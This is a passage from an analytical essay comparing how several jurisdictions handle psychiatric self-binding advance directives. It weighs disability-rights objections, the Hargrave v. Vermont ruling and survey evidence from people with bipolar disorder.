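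| Jurisdiction | What the document can do | When it takes effect | How the person changes or cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Bind the patient to treatment requested in advance, if a judge approves | In circumstances the patient has described | In writing, under the same conditions as for making it |
| Washington State | Bind the patient to treatment requested in advance | On criteria the patient sets | After losing capacity, only if the patient kept that right |
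| Virginia | Record consent that stands over a later objection | When clinicians find incapacity | By formal steps |
| Germany | Refuse treatment, even during commitment | On loss of capacity | No formalities |
| England and Wales | Inform clinicians and refuse a few treatments | On loss of capacity | No formalities |
| Scotland | Guide treatment, but clinicians can override it | On loss of capacity | In writing |
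| India | Guide treatment, but clinicians can override it | When an assessment finds incapacity | By making a new one, after at least three months |
| Victoria | Guide the treating psychiatrist | On involuntary admission | By a signed, dated and witnessed statement |

### Whether the request permits force

In England and Wales, a patient's earlier request or consent to be detained does not give anyone the power to detain them. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, professionals may detain someone whose mental disorder warrants it, for their own health or safety or to protect others. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes valid advance refusals of treatment binding, but not advance requests. Even refusals mostly lose their force once a psychiatric patient is detained. Gloeckler and colleagues report that psychiatric refusals have legal force only for electroconvulsive therapy and for treatment in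 the community.

P's document can still influence the outcome as evidence, because "health or safety" leaves room for judgment and his earlier episodes show what will probably happen to his health in this one.

The Mental Health Act 2025 doesn't change this, because clinicians can still depart from an advance choice document, the new name for a document like P's. The Act gives refusals more force, since clinicians will need a compelling reason to give a detained patient medication that the patient validly refused in advance. It also raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm. That could make it harder to detain P in the first days of an episode, when he most wants to be detained.

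Ministers bring most of the Act's provisions into force by regulation, in stages, rather than at Royal Assent, and the government expects the whole reform to take about ten years. P therefore can't assume in late 2026 that a particular duty already applies to his doctors. Gloeckler and colleagues found a similar delay in Northern Ireland, where a Mental Capacity Act passed in 2016 to replace separate mental health legislation was still not fully in force nine years later.

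German law protects refusals much more strongly. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) explains that the same sections of the Civil Code govern directives about physical and mental illness. Doctors may treat someone against their will only if the treatment is consistent with the person's directive. If Ruth lived in Germany and had refused olanzapine in her directive, staff could still detain her in hospital as a danger to others, but they could not give her the drug.

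This is close to the psychiatric will that Szasz wanted. It means a German hospital can have a patient it is not allowed to release, because he is dangerous, or to treat, because he refused treatment in advance. Without treatment, he may never recover enough to leave.

But German law does much less for a patient who wants to be treated despite his later refusal. Potthoff and colleagues note that it has no explicit provision for self-binding directives. In Germany, P would have to wait until he met the ordinary criteria for detention, which is the delay he wants to avoid.

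In the Australian state of Victoria, P could not use his document to get into hospital, because a psychiatric advance statement there takes effect only when staff admit a person involuntarily. It can influence what happens on the ward, but it can't override the treating psychiatrist's decision. Victoria does allow binding directives about medical treatment generally, under a different statute. In New South Wales, the courts recognise medical advance directives, but the state has no legislation on psychiatric ones.

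The law in most American states was similar in 2006. Swanson, McCrary and colleagues wrote in *Superseding Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2006) that if incapacitated patients resisted treatment they had requested in advance, no clearly identified legal mechanism except involuntary commitment could enforce the request. Virginia and Washington now offer something closer to what P wants.

In Virginia, a person can use a general advance directive to consent to treatment that will go ahead even if they object while incapacitated. A health care provider must certify that the person understands what this means. The certificate is required only for this use of the directive, so someone who just wants to name a preferred drug does not need one. This matches the safeguard to the risk, and the London pilot's optional statement about capacity would be stronger if it were required for people who choose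 to bind themselves.

Washington's legislature went further in 2003. Its statute lets a hospital admit someone who refuses admission if, when well, she consented to inpatient treatment in a directive and chose not to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. A doctor or psychiatric nurse practitioner must first examine her, find together with another professional that she lacks capacity, and conclude that no less restrictive setting would do. Her advance consent lasts at most fourteen days. If she still refuses after that, the hospital must release her unless she meets the ordinary criteria for commitment.

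Ruth's three weeks would therefore shrink to two. Gloeckler and colleagues note that a person in Washington can make the directive take effect without a finding of incapacity. This makes little difference to admission, because a patient who still has capacity can refuse admission or revoke the directive. So Washington law lets the directive override a refusal of admission only when the patient lacks capacity, even if the patient chose a trigger unrelated to capacity.

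### What a Dutch directive adds

The Netherlands has had two versions of its legislation on self-binding directives. In 2008 it added a section on them to its law on compulsory psychiatric admission, the *Wet Bopz*, which gave patients the right to ask an independent adviser for help with a directive. The Bopz covered only compulsory care in hospital. The Dutch article with the ten requirements described directives as holding even when the patient did not pose the danger that ordinary commitment required.

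On 1 January 2020, the Dutch Compulsory Mental Health Care Act (Wvggz) replaced the Bopz for people with psychiatric disorders. *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, published in 2023 on the government's consultation website, Internetconsultatie, combines the Act with proposed amendments. The Act lists the decisions that allow staff to give care over a patient's resistance, mainly a judge's care authorisation and an emergency order from the mayor. The list does not include self-binding directives.

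The directive instead helps staff obtain the authorisation. It must describe the circumstances in which compulsory care is needed to prevent "serious harm", and the judge must still find that the ordinary criteria are met. Under those criteria, the patient's behaviour must cause serious harm because of a mental disorder, voluntary care must be impossible, and the compulsory care must be proportionate, likely to work, and the least burdensome option.

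Dutch law defines serious harm much more broadly than danger to life. It covers a considerable risk of severe psychological, material or financial damage, serious neglect, or social ruin. It also includes threats to a person's safety from falling under someone else's influence, and disruptive behaviour that provokes aggression. P let in strangers who robbed him and went out to confront crack dealers, so his past episodes would fit these criteria well. If he lived in the Netherlands, doctors might be able to justify compulsion without his directive. The directive could instead serve as evidence to a psychiatrist that fast speech and "bible-bashing" have led to these harms before.

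The Act also requires staff to honour a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless he can't reasonably weigh his own interests and the wish goes against them, his life is in acute danger, or someone else faces a considerable risk of serious harm. On its face, this protects Ruth's refusal if she still has capacity and only her job is at risk. Gloeckler and colleagues add that the law implies that a patient must lose capacity before a directive takes effect, but doesn't explicitly require a formal assessment.

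So a Dutch court would probably have to consider capacity before enforcing the directive described earlier, under which two of eight signs could lead to six weeks of detention. A clearer statute would explicitly require a capacity assessment. Under the present wording, a busy psychiatrist could record the signs, the disorder and the harm without asking whether the patient can still decide.

Since 2020, Dutch patients have also been able to bind themselves to measures outside hospital. The Act allows compulsory medication and supervision at home, and restrictions on how a person lives, including her use of a phone or other means of communication. Ruth calls old colleagues after midnight when she is becoming manic. A Dutch directive could ask staff to stop those calls and start her medication at home, which would protect her job with much less force than three weeks on a ward.

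### Making and cancelling a valid directive

To make a Dutch directive, a person must be at least 16 and able to weigh her interests in relation to her psychiatric care. She writes it with her care manager, the clinician responsible for her care. It must state the circumstances that call for compulsion, the care she accepts, the maximum length of that care, when it should end, how long the directive is valid, and whom to contact. A care plan accompanies it. An independent doctor assesses her capacity, and then she, the care manager and the hospital's medical director sign the directive.

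The medical director sends copies to her representative, the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others. The Dutch prosecutor, who has to start the legal procedure, therefore already has a copy. This solves a problem that the London team met, where most of the professionals in a crisis did not use the document.

Cancelling the directive requires the same steps as making it. Ruth therefore can't cancel it while manic, because the independent doctor would find that she couldn't weigh her interests. Some rule like this is necessary because the patient will probably want to cancel the directive in exactly the circumstances it was written for.

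The rule is harder to defend when Ruth is well. If she decides in May that she would rather risk her job than return to the ward, she needs a doctor's assessment and two other signatures to withdraw her consent to force. She needed those safeguards when she gave up some of her freedom, but it's hard to see why she should need all of them to take it back. A simpler rule could accept a signed withdrawal at once and let her clinicians contest it within a few days if they had evidence that she lacked capacity. If nobody contested it, the directive would be void.

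Washington requires each person who signs a directive to state whether she may revoke it after clinicians have found that she lacks capacity. Someone who wants the directive to override her later refusals would presumably give up that right, while someone who mainly wants the hospital to know her preferred drugs can keep it. This is better than one rule for everybody, provided that the person understands the question. A patient who ticks the wrong box may discover in hospital that she can't leave, so whoever helps her with the form should ask her to explain this choice in her own words.

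India requires people to register psychiatric directives with a review board. They can change a directive only by making a new one, at least three months after the last. The waiting period doesn't apply to directives about physical illness. It might stop someone in early mania from revoking a careful plan, but it also delays changes by a patient who has just had a terrible reaction to the drug she asked for. In Germany and in England and Wales, people can change or revoke their documents without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense where directives mainly refuse treatment, since a person who changes her mind is then accepting care.

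### From the first sign to the judge

Suppose Ruth lives in Utrecht, has a valid directive, and shows two of her warning signs on 1 June. If she accepts her medication, no court order is needed. If she refuses, her clinician can ask the public prosecutor to prepare a petition. Her sister could instead report the problem to the municipality, which has up to fourteen days to investigate. If the municipality sees no need for compulsion but certain close relatives still do, it must pass the case to the prosecutor. P's family might value this rule, because they often reported the start of an episode to a team that then did nothing.

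*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes what happens next. The prosecutor involves a medical director, who appoints an independent psychiatrist to examine Ruth. The psychiatrist's statement must cover her symptoms, a provisional diagnosis, the link between her disorder and the risk of harm, and the compulsory care she needs. The care manager proposes a care plan, and the medical director checks it against the law and returns the file to the prosecutor. The prosecutor then petitions a civil judge, who decides whether to authorise the care. Ruth has a right to a lawyer, and the court assigns one if she has none.

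Ruth can also try to avoid compulsion by writing her own plan with her family or friends. Under the Act as it stood in 2023, she had three days to ask to do this, and the medical director had two more days to decide. If he agreed, the procedure stopped for two weeks. He could refuse if preventing the harm could not wait or if an earlier plan had failed. For most patients, this is a valuable chance to avoid force. But Ruth already wrote a plan in March, and a manic patient who argues well could use a new plan to postpone the earlier one.

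Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation on the basis of a directive can take more than four weeks, which is longer than the three-week maximum admission Ruth asked for. By the time the judge decides, she may have resigned, frightened her children and spent her savings. She may also be ill enough for an emergency admission, which needs no directive.

Scholten, van Melle and Widdershoven analysed the new Act in 2021 and proposed reforming it. The timetable explains their objection, because a directive is supposed to allow earlier treatment. Van Melle et al. (2023) also found the procedure highly complex and lengthy. Much of it repeats earlier checks. An independent doctor, the care manager and the medical director have already approved the patient's directive and its care plan, but in the crisis an independent psychiatrist, a care manager and a medical director start the checks again.

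Some repetition is necessary, because a doctor's assessment of Ruth in March can't establish whether she is manic in June. That requires a new examination, but nobody needs to write a new care plan if the one attached to her directive still fits.

The emergency route is faster but not designed for her case. *The Use of Coercive Interventions in Mental Health Care* explains that under the old Bopz, a mayor could order a short admission on a doctor's certificate if there was immediate danger. The Wvggz still allows a mayor's order in very urgent situations. Someone who has slept badly for three nights and overspent by a few hundred pounds is unlikely to qualify.

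These complaints are older than the Wvggz. In *Choosing to limit choice*, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) argued that the 2008 rules had so many detailed requirements that they threatened to undermine the empowerment of patients. The 2020 Act was meant to strengthen patients' legal position, but Nauta and Meynen think it has increased bureaucracy and taken up time that staff could have spent on care. Scholten and colleagues report that few patients have completed a directive and that doctors have rarely given compulsory care on the basis of one.

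### Proposals for a faster procedure

In 2023 the Dutch government consulted on a bill that would have created a separate route for directives. According to Internetconsultatie, the bill followed the Act's first official evaluation and aimed to strengthen patients' rights and make the law more workable.

Under the proposal, a care manager who thought the circumstances described in the directive had arisen would tell the medical director. A psychiatrist would then report on Ruth's present health, on any serious harm, and on whether the circumstances matched her description. The medical director would send this report to the prosecutor with the directive and its care plan. If the prosecutor agreed that the criteria were met, he would petition the judge immediately.

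The care manager could then start temporary compulsory care without waiting for the judge. Staff could use only the kinds of care proposed in the petition, and the care would end when the judge ruled or the legal time limit ran out. The care manager would have to give written reasons, and Ruth could complain.

This would remove the wait for a hearing, which is an improvement. It would not allow treatment any earlier than the ordinary threshold does, since the temporary care would still require serious harm and all the other criteria. A psychiatrist, a medical director and a prosecutor would also have to act before treatment could start, so the time saved would depend on how quickly they worked. The law was still under discussion in January 2026, when *Verwarde personen* (2026), a short Dutch policy note, called for a simpler system that combines quick action with good legal safeguards.

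Washington uses a different order, in which clinicians decide on admission first and a patient who objects can immediately ask a court for release. In Virginia, two professionals usually confirm incapacity, but a patient may choose in advance to let a single clinician make the finding for psychiatric admission. This saves time when a second professional is hard to find, but it also removes the person most likely to notice a mistake by the first.

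Suppose Ruth's directive leads to ten proposed admissions over her life and, as in the earlier invented figures, she is manic in about nine of them. If every admission waits four weeks for a judge, she waits four weeks while manic nine times, and the judge may spare her one wrongful admission. If clinicians admit her at once and a judge reviews the case within three days, she gets early treatment nine times and may wrongly lose up to three days of freedom once.

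Review by an independent judge is still worthwhile, even if the hearing comes after the admission. Assessors make many more mistakes when they rely on the directive's list of signs, and clinicians who have already confirmed their own view are unlikely to notice those mistakes. Fourteen days, as in Washington, also seems a sensible limit for a stay based on advance consent, with a new decision if the patient needs longer.

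### Who answers for the decision

A doctor who reads P's directive can get into trouble either by detaining him without legal grounds or by leaving him at home to come to harm. Where the directive gives no power to detain, P's signature would probably not protect a doctor who detained him on that basis alone. Departing from the directive is usually safer for the doctor.

Pennsylvania's law, known as Act 194, took effect in January 2005, and Swanson and colleagues consider it typical. Three of its provisions let physicians depart from a directive. The first leaves ordinary commitment law unchanged, so a commitment order overrides the directive. The second applies when a physician can't in good conscience follow an agent's instructions because they go against accepted clinical practice. The physician may refuse after making every reasonable effort to transfer the patient to a willing provider,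 and may discharge the patient if no transfer is possible. The third protects physicians from criminal charges, civil claims and professional discipline if they depart from a directive in good faith on the ground that it violates clinical standards.

Some of this latitude is reasonable, for instance when a blood test rules out the drug Ruth chose. Swanson and colleagues also accept that a doctor may have good reason to doubt a refusal of electroconvulsive therapy from someone who has never had it and is now dangerously depressed. They add that psychiatric patients have often experienced the treatment they are refusing. A psychiatrist would struggle to argue that someone who has taken haloperidol during several admissions doesn't know what he is refusing.

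But the law protects advance refusals of treatment better than advance requests for it. In *Hargrave v. Vermont*, a federal appeals court struck down a state law that let professionals override certain advance refusals of medication. That decision does little to help patients who ask for treatment in advance. Swanson and colleagues also warn that laws meant to increase patients' control may end up increasing doctors' discretion.

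Fear of being sued may also affect how doctors use their discretion. Swanson and McCrary surveyed 301 physicians at academic medical centres in Texas about hypothetical end-of-life cases. Those with extremely defensive attitudes to the law were more likely to define futile treatment in a way that gave them the most room to override patients' wishes. The study didn't concern psychiatry, so it is only weak evidence of how a psychiatrist who fears being sued would treat P's request. Such a psychiatrist might detain P to avoid blame for a suicide, or leave him at home to avoid a claim for unlawful detention.

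The slow Dutch procedure has an advantage here, because a judge decides whether to authorise compulsory care, which relieves the doctor of that decision and gives him clear legal cover. The authorisation doesn't oblige him to act, however, because under the Act staff *may* give compulsory care when the criteria are met. GGZ Oost Brabant (2024), a Dutch mental health provider, tells patients that a directive accommodates their wishes as far as possible and may avoid heavier intervention, but that this is sometimes still necessary.

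Patients like P would benefit from a modest Swiss rule that requires doctors to record why they didn't follow an advance directive. Swiss doctors must follow a valid directive unless it breaks the law or they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. Directives have less force during involuntary commitment, when staff need only take a psychiatric directive into account. A law on self-binding directives could protect doctors who follow a valid document in good faith and require written reasons from those who don't. After recovering, P could read why his team left him at home and use those reasons to rewrite his directive before the next episode.

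## Disability rights and the charge of discrimination

Virginia and Washington let staff use a self-binding directive to override a patient's later refusal only after clinicians find that the patient lacks decision-making capacity, and most defenders of these directives want that safeguard. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities regards such findings as discrimination and wants states to stop relying on them. Other critics say psychiatric directives are too weak, because doctors can override them in situations where they would have to follow a directive about physical illness.

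### Article 12 and the capacity test

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006. By 2019 it had 177 ratifications, but the United States had not ratified it. The Convention covers people with long-term mental impairments, so it would cover Ruth and P. Article 12 gives them legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means they can both hold rights and duties and exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an injection. States must offer support to people who need it to exercise their legal capacity, and must have safeguards to ensure respect for their "rights, will and preferences".

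*General comment No. 1* (2014), by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, is the official interpretation of the article. The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, its term for decision-making skills, which vary between people and from day to day. It holds that someone who lacks these skills keeps full legal capacity. It therefore rejects taking legal capacity away because of a diagnosis, because a decision seems likely to turn out badly, or because the person can't understand and weigh the relevant information. Gergel and Owen's capacity assessment relies on the last ground.

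The Committee objects that assessors apply this test to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that they presume they can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. The first objection has some force in psychiatry. A man who refuses a hip replacement on a whim will probably never face an assessment, while Ruth faces one because of her history. The second objection would also rule out criminal courts' decisions about whether someone meant to kill, since those require the same kind of judgment.

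The Committee wants states to abolish forced treatment and substitute decision-making, in which somebody else decides for the person. In 2014 it defined substitute decision-making by three features: the law removes the person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision rests on the person's supposed best interests. The definition required all three, so a capacity-sensitive directive might have fallen outside it, because staff who follow the directive are carrying out Ruth's own instructions. The Committee later corrected the definition by replacing "and" with "or", so any one feature is now enough, and taking away Ruth's power to refuse admission for three weeks meets the first.

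Two other UN bodies, the Human Rights Committee and the subcommittee on the prevention of torture, do not support an absolute ban on involuntary treatment, according to Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*. But the disability committee has kept to its position. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that it still cited the 2014 comment in its recommendations to North Korea in 2025.

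### Advance planning without the test

The Committee nevertheless favours advance planning. It holds that all disabled people have a right to plan ahead and should get help if they want it. It also says the person should specify in the directive when it takes effect and when it stops, and that neither point should depend on a finding that they lack mental capacity. This would suit P, who could name fast speech and "bible-bashing" as his trigger without anyone needing to assess him.

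But the Committee also says advance instructions are to be followed when people "may not be in a position to communicate their wishes to others". It adds that others must respect a person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis. P clearly communicates his wishes two weeks into an episode, when he phones his psychiatrist to declare his directive void. If others must respect that decision, the call cancels the directive.

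Scholten and colleagues found that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reaches the same conclusion, maintaining that people with psychosocial disabilities must always keep the right to modify their will, even while a directive is in force. On this reading, a directive helps someone in a coma and perhaps someone with dementia whose wishes nobody can determine. It has almost no effect during mania, when people usually express strong and unambiguous wishes.

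If the trigger instead prevails over P's phone call, the Committee has endorsed capacity-insensitive directives, which are the hardest to justify. The Dutch document that allowed six weeks of detention on two signs out of eight would come close to the Committee's description, because it relied on listed signs and, as Gergel and Owen read it, required no capacity assessment. Ruth would be taken to hospital because of her listed signs when she was well, in love and overspending on holiday, although she could explain exactly why she didn't need to go. A committee opposed to all forced treatment probably didn't intend this.

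Scholten and colleagues doubt that the proposal can work. They cite research suggesting that patients mostly prefer capacity-sensitive self-binding directives, and they think the Committee will struggle to explain why a clear refusal in the crisis should not count as revocation. The reply that P chose to give up the power to revoke would be hard to reconcile with the Committee's view that people must be able to end a support arrangement at any time, and that treatment needs the free and informed consent of the person concerned. Without a capacity test, the Committee has no way to distinguish a phone call that should cancel the directive from the one P warned his doctors about.

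### Whether the earlier wish is the person's will

Scholten and colleagues would keep the Convention's emphasis on support and assess the patient's capacity after support has been given. By autonomy they mean control over the course of one's life, not negative liberty. Staff must first try to help the patient decide, for instance by finding a quiet room, reducing a sedative or calling a friend. If she still lacks capacity, someone else must make the decision she would have made with capacity. That person must look first to her directive, then her earlier stated wishes, then her values, and to her medical interests only as a last resort.

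They test this on an invented patient, Daniel, who is 23 and has schizophrenia. He arrives at hospital after hitting his head against a wall, and he believes the psychiatrist wants to poison him. His sister produces a directive in which he rejects haloperidol and asks for a low dose of a drug such as olanzapine or quetiapine. If staff must follow his present refusal, he gets neither drug, and the directive makes no difference. Under Scholten and colleagues' proposal, staff should try to get him to take one of the drugs he chose.

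This reply fits the phrase "rights, will and preferences" quite well. Scholten and colleagues draw on the psychiatrist George Szmukler, who separates a person's will from their preferences much as German law separates a "free will" from a "natural will". On this view, people express their will only when they can give valid consent, and otherwise express only preferences. Ruth's March document would then state her will, and her June demand to leave would state a preference. The Committee usually treats will and preferences as one thing, but staff can't follow both when they conflict, and always following the June demand would respect Ruth's preference but ignore her will.

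Staff still have to decide which statement expresses her will, and the Committee forbids them to do so by testing her mental capacity. It allows a "best interpretation of will and preferences" when staff have made significant efforts and still can't determine what a person wants. A defender of self-binding directives could argue that Ruth's contradictory statements make her wishes impossible to determine, and that her directive is the best interpretation available. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner have proposed something similar. In their model, a person who falls below a threshold of decision-making ability keeps her legal capacity, and somebody who knows her well acts on the intentions that best fit her identity.

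Ruth's sister would then act much like a substitute decision-maker, but the law would record the decision as Ruth's own. Scholten and colleagues worry that this makes supporters harder to hold accountable. This is a serious drawback because if Ruth later wants to complain about her detention, someone else needs to be answerable for it.

The phrase also includes rights, among them liberty and physical integrity. Even if Ruth wills her admission, it doesn't follow that nurses may hold her down to inject her. Scholten and colleagues are inclined to think that the benefit of forcing the drug on Daniel would not outweigh the psychological harm. They would let him calm down, then try again to persuade him. Their other patient, Debby, wrote when well that she wanted no contact with her ex-husband during an episode, but when manic she insists on seeing him. If persuasion fails, they would allow a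 supervised visit. Neither patient asked in advance for force, so these cases support P's request only in part. They give doctors a strong reason to carry out his directive, but using force also requires an argument about the harm he faces.

Scholten and colleagues answer the charge of discrimination by arguing that the same capacity test applies to everyone, that many people with mental disorders pass it, and that a substantial share of people without such disorders fail it. But the Convention also prohibits rules with a discriminatory effect, and a neutral test has that effect if doctors use it mainly on psychiatric patients. Hospitals could reduce the problem by assessing patients on cardiac wards as well as psychiatric ones whenever refusing treatment would have grave consequences and there is reason to doubt the patient's capacity. The proposal would also end detention based on a mental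 disorder and a risk of harm, so it would discriminate much less than the commitment laws P lives under now.

### Objections from survivors

People who call themselves survivors of psychiatry helped to write the Convention. The World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry's *Implementation Manual for the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2008) presents their view and includes the sentence "Free and informed consent can only be given by the person concerned". P could agree, since he is the person concerned and he gave his consent. The manual's testimony about what force does to people is a more serious objection to his plan.

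One contributor, whom staff held down and drugged, describes flashbacks "worse than any 'diagnosis' I was given before then", and would "far rather have been sent to the police station". Another says of her long hospital stay that "people treat their animals better than many psychiatric patients are treated". She lost a management job, custody of a child and her friends as a result. Ruth wants early admission to protect her job and her children, but this woman's experience suggests that admission can cause the same losses. The accounts come from a campaigning manual and can't show how often this happens. Ruth also knows what four episodes have done to her, and P has been through compulsory treatment and still asks for it.

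*The Implementation of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (Russo and Wooley, 2020), written by researchers who have undergone forced treatment, criticises a German manifesto for humane psychiatry that promises patients a choice of services. They consider the choices "almost all biomedically framed", and the manifesto doesn't mention a right to refuse all of them. They quote the activist Matthias Seibt, "Everything has to improve. But nothing is allowed to change", and fear that psychiatry will absorb the Convention as it absorbed peer support.

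Self-binding directives are open to a similar suspicion. Szasz proposed his psychiatric will mainly to keep doctors out, and hospitals now offer patients forms that may get them admitted earlier. Ruth can also choose only from the services near her. The World Network's manual describes an American study in which people who could choose between a crisis hostel and hospital recovered better, felt more in control and used fewer conventional crisis services than people who could only go to hospital. If there were a hostel like that near Ruth, her directive could name it ahead of any ward. The study doesn't show that a hostel would hold someone in early mania who wants to leave.

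The manual's example of support without force comes from Skåne in Sweden. A personal ombudsperson there, often a social worker, acts for people whom other services find hard to reach, and does only what the client wants. Winning a client's trust can take months, and some clients first talk to their ombudsperson through a letter box. An ombudsperson would be excellent support for Ruth while she wrote her directive. In June, though, the same rule would require the ombudsperson to help her send the resignation letter.

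The survivors accept that, on their position, police and courts should treat people in crisis like anyone else, and they would replace the insanity defence with a neutral test such as actual criminal intent. But a prosecution could do P as much damage as an admission. Refusing to let him sign also treats his competent decision as worth less than other people's. Gergel and colleagues suspect that much of the concern about vulnerable signatories rests on assumptions by people who have never had such an illness. Only 12 responses to their bipolar survey mentioned undue influence or hampered clinical judgment. Survivors' organisations do have experience of such illness, so their objection deserves more weight than an outsider's, but they can't speak for P.

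### *Hargrave v. Vermont*

In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a different argument about equality, based on American disability law. The case concerned a directive refusing treatment. Any adult in Vermont could sign a durable power of attorney for health care, which named someone to decide for them if they lost capacity and could limit their treatment. In 1998 the legislature passed Act 114, which let health professionals ask a family court for permission to medicate committed psychiatric patients and mentally ill prisoners against their will. If the patient's document prohibited the medication, staff had to follow it for 45 days. If the patient had not significantly improved by then and was still incompetent, the court could authorise the medication regardless of the document.

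Nancy Hargrave had paranoid schizophrenia and had been in the state hospital several times. In 1997 staff medicated her against her will after she was found incompetent. In April 1999, while out of hospital, she signed a document refusing all psychiatric medication and electroconvulsive therapy. Thirteen days later she sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids public bodies to exclude qualified people from their programmes because of a disability.

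Vermont argued that committed patients posed a direct threat to others and so lost the protection of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The judges replied that a court could commit someone who endangered only herself, and that nobody reassessed the danger when overriding a patient's document at least 45 days later. Vermont also argued that anyone's document could be set aside, since a probate court could suspend it when appointing a guardian. But among patients who had lost competence, only the mentally ill could also have their documents overridden in family court. The state claimed that Act 114 treated these patients differently because they had been committed, not because they were mentally ill. This failed because Vermont could also commit people with untreated tuberculosis, and Act 114 didn't apply to them.

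The court upheld an order that stopped Vermont from using these provisions to override directives outside emergencies. It did not question the finding of incompetence. The American judges took equality to mean that people who had lost competence should have equally secure directives, whatever had caused the loss. The UN Committee would reject the finding of incompetence as well as the override.

The judges also left Vermont free to raise the competence required to sign any such document, or to let courts override any incompetent person's directive that substantially burdened the state's interests. The state could therefore achieve equality by weakening everyone's directives. The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Hargrave revoked her document during the case, and the suit continued on behalf of other patients.

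Paul Appelbaum (2004), a psychiatrist who co-wrote the article about J.S., warned in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and the Treatment of Committed Patients* that hospitals might fill with people they could neither treat nor discharge. He wrote that in states where a judge must find a patient incompetent before staff can force medication, judges typically authorise it in more than 90% of cases. A binding refusal would take away the judges' discretion. A reader replied in *Hargrave v. Vermont and the Quality of Care* that Appelbaum was suggesting "the sky is falling" over a modest ruling.

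The evidence so far suggests that few directives refuse all psychiatric treatment. Scholten and colleagues count 402 psychiatric directives analysed in American, British and Indian studies, and none did so. Many of the patients had help from people connected to the services when writing their directives, which probably reduced the number of refusals. But the 402 included 55 from disputes before a Scottish tribunal, where blanket refusals should be most common. Blanket refusals do exist, as Hargrave's directive shows, and even one such patient is a real problem for a ward.

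### Equal force for refusals and for requests

The ruling helps P less than it helps Hargrave. Doctors can follow her document by leaving her alone, but to follow his they have to agree that treatment is appropriate, find a bed and stop him from leaving. A heart patient can't compel a surgeon to operate by asking in advance, so P has no right to a particular treatment on grounds of equality.

The equality argument does help P once a doctor is willing to provide the treatment. Suppose a man with diabetes becomes confused and pushes glucose away when his blood sugar falls, and has told his colleagues to give it to him anyway. Few people would say that his confused refusal cancels the instruction. If earlier consent can survive an incapable patient's protest elsewhere in medicine, a rule that it never can in psychiatry needs a justification. One difference is that the diabetic man recovers within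 minutes, whereas P may spend weeks on a ward. That justifies stricter safeguards for P, such as an end date and an early hearing, but not ignoring what he asked for.

The comparison supports only directives that take effect when the patient loses decision-making capacity. A heart patient who still has capacity can refuse surgery, whatever they signed earlier. A law that let only psychiatric patients sign away that right would single them out, as Act 114 did. Virginia avoids this problem, at least formally, by putting its consent clause in the general advance directive that any adult can sign.

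Some laws treat psychiatric patients unequally by making their advance refusals easier to override and their advance requests for treatment easier to carry out. Gloeckler and colleagues compared Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and found that all three make advance refusals of treatment for physical illness binding, even when refusing may shorten the person's life. Only Germany gives psychiatric refusals the same force. Swiss doctors can override them if the patient meets the criteria for involuntary commitment, which don't require a loss of capacity. Dutch doctors can override them during involuntary treatment, while special rules on self-binding directives help doctors give treatment that the patient requested.

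Both Dutch departures from ordinary medical law make treatment more likely, which supports the survivors' suspicion that psychiatry honours patients' choices only when it agrees with them. A legislature that wants self-binding directives to serve patients should enforce the refusals in them as well as the requests. If staff may give Ruth quetiapine over her objection because she asked for it in March, they should need an equally strong reason to give her olanzapine, which she refused in the same directive.

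## What happens when directives are used

Few countries enforce self-binding directives, so few people have used one. Most researchers have therefore asked people what they think of the idea. Their answers are useful, but someone who approves of a plan for their own detention may feel quite differently when it is carried out.

### What people with bipolar disorder want

The Bipolar UK survey, in which 719 of 932 respondents with the disorder (77%) endorsed self-binding, is still the largest source. The charity emailed 20,134 people in autumn 2017. The questionnaire was opened by 3,418 people and finished by 1,131 patients and carers, a response rate that Gergel and colleagues give as 5.61%. They think people who already knew or cared about advance planning were more likely to answer. The 719 supporters are less than 4% of the people emailed. Hundreds of people in Britain want to bind themselves,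 which is a good reason to offer them the chance, but a health service could not use the 77% to predict how many of its patients would accept.

The respondents were also mostly white, female and well educated. Of the 565 people whose written reasons the team analysed, 492 were white British and only six described themselves as Black, not counting people of mixed background. The survey therefore gives almost no information about Black patients, who trusted services less, according to participants in the London pilot.

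Among the 565 people who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour. That probably overstates support, because only 31% of undecided people gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents.

The supporters mostly wrote about how illness distorts their judgment, and only eight presented a directive as a way to reduce the risk of suicide. One supporter, who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Gergel and colleagues conclude that most respondents saw impaired decision-making as the reason for overriding a refusal, which would favour capacity-sensitive directives. The evidence for this is strongest for severe episodes, because the question mentioned only "an episode of illness" and many answers describe people who were very unwell. The respondents were not asked what should happen in the first days of an episode,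 when they might still be able to decide.

About half of the opponents (33 of 65) had practical worries. They mainly feared that they would change their minds while well and never update the form. One had a controlling family and found it daunting to be committed to a plan forever. Another 26 thought that their decisions when ill were valid. Overriding those decisions would be disrespectful or a breach of their rights, according to 26 opponents, one of whom wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

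One opponent felt happy and productive when manic and did far more damage when depressed, but assumed that a psychiatrist would press for a directive covering mania as well. A few others, by contrast, trusted their doctors and did not want an earlier guess about treatment to "shackle and fetter" them "with red tape". A legislature could leave both kinds of opponent alone by making directives voluntary, but it could not satisfy both by making them stronger or weaker.

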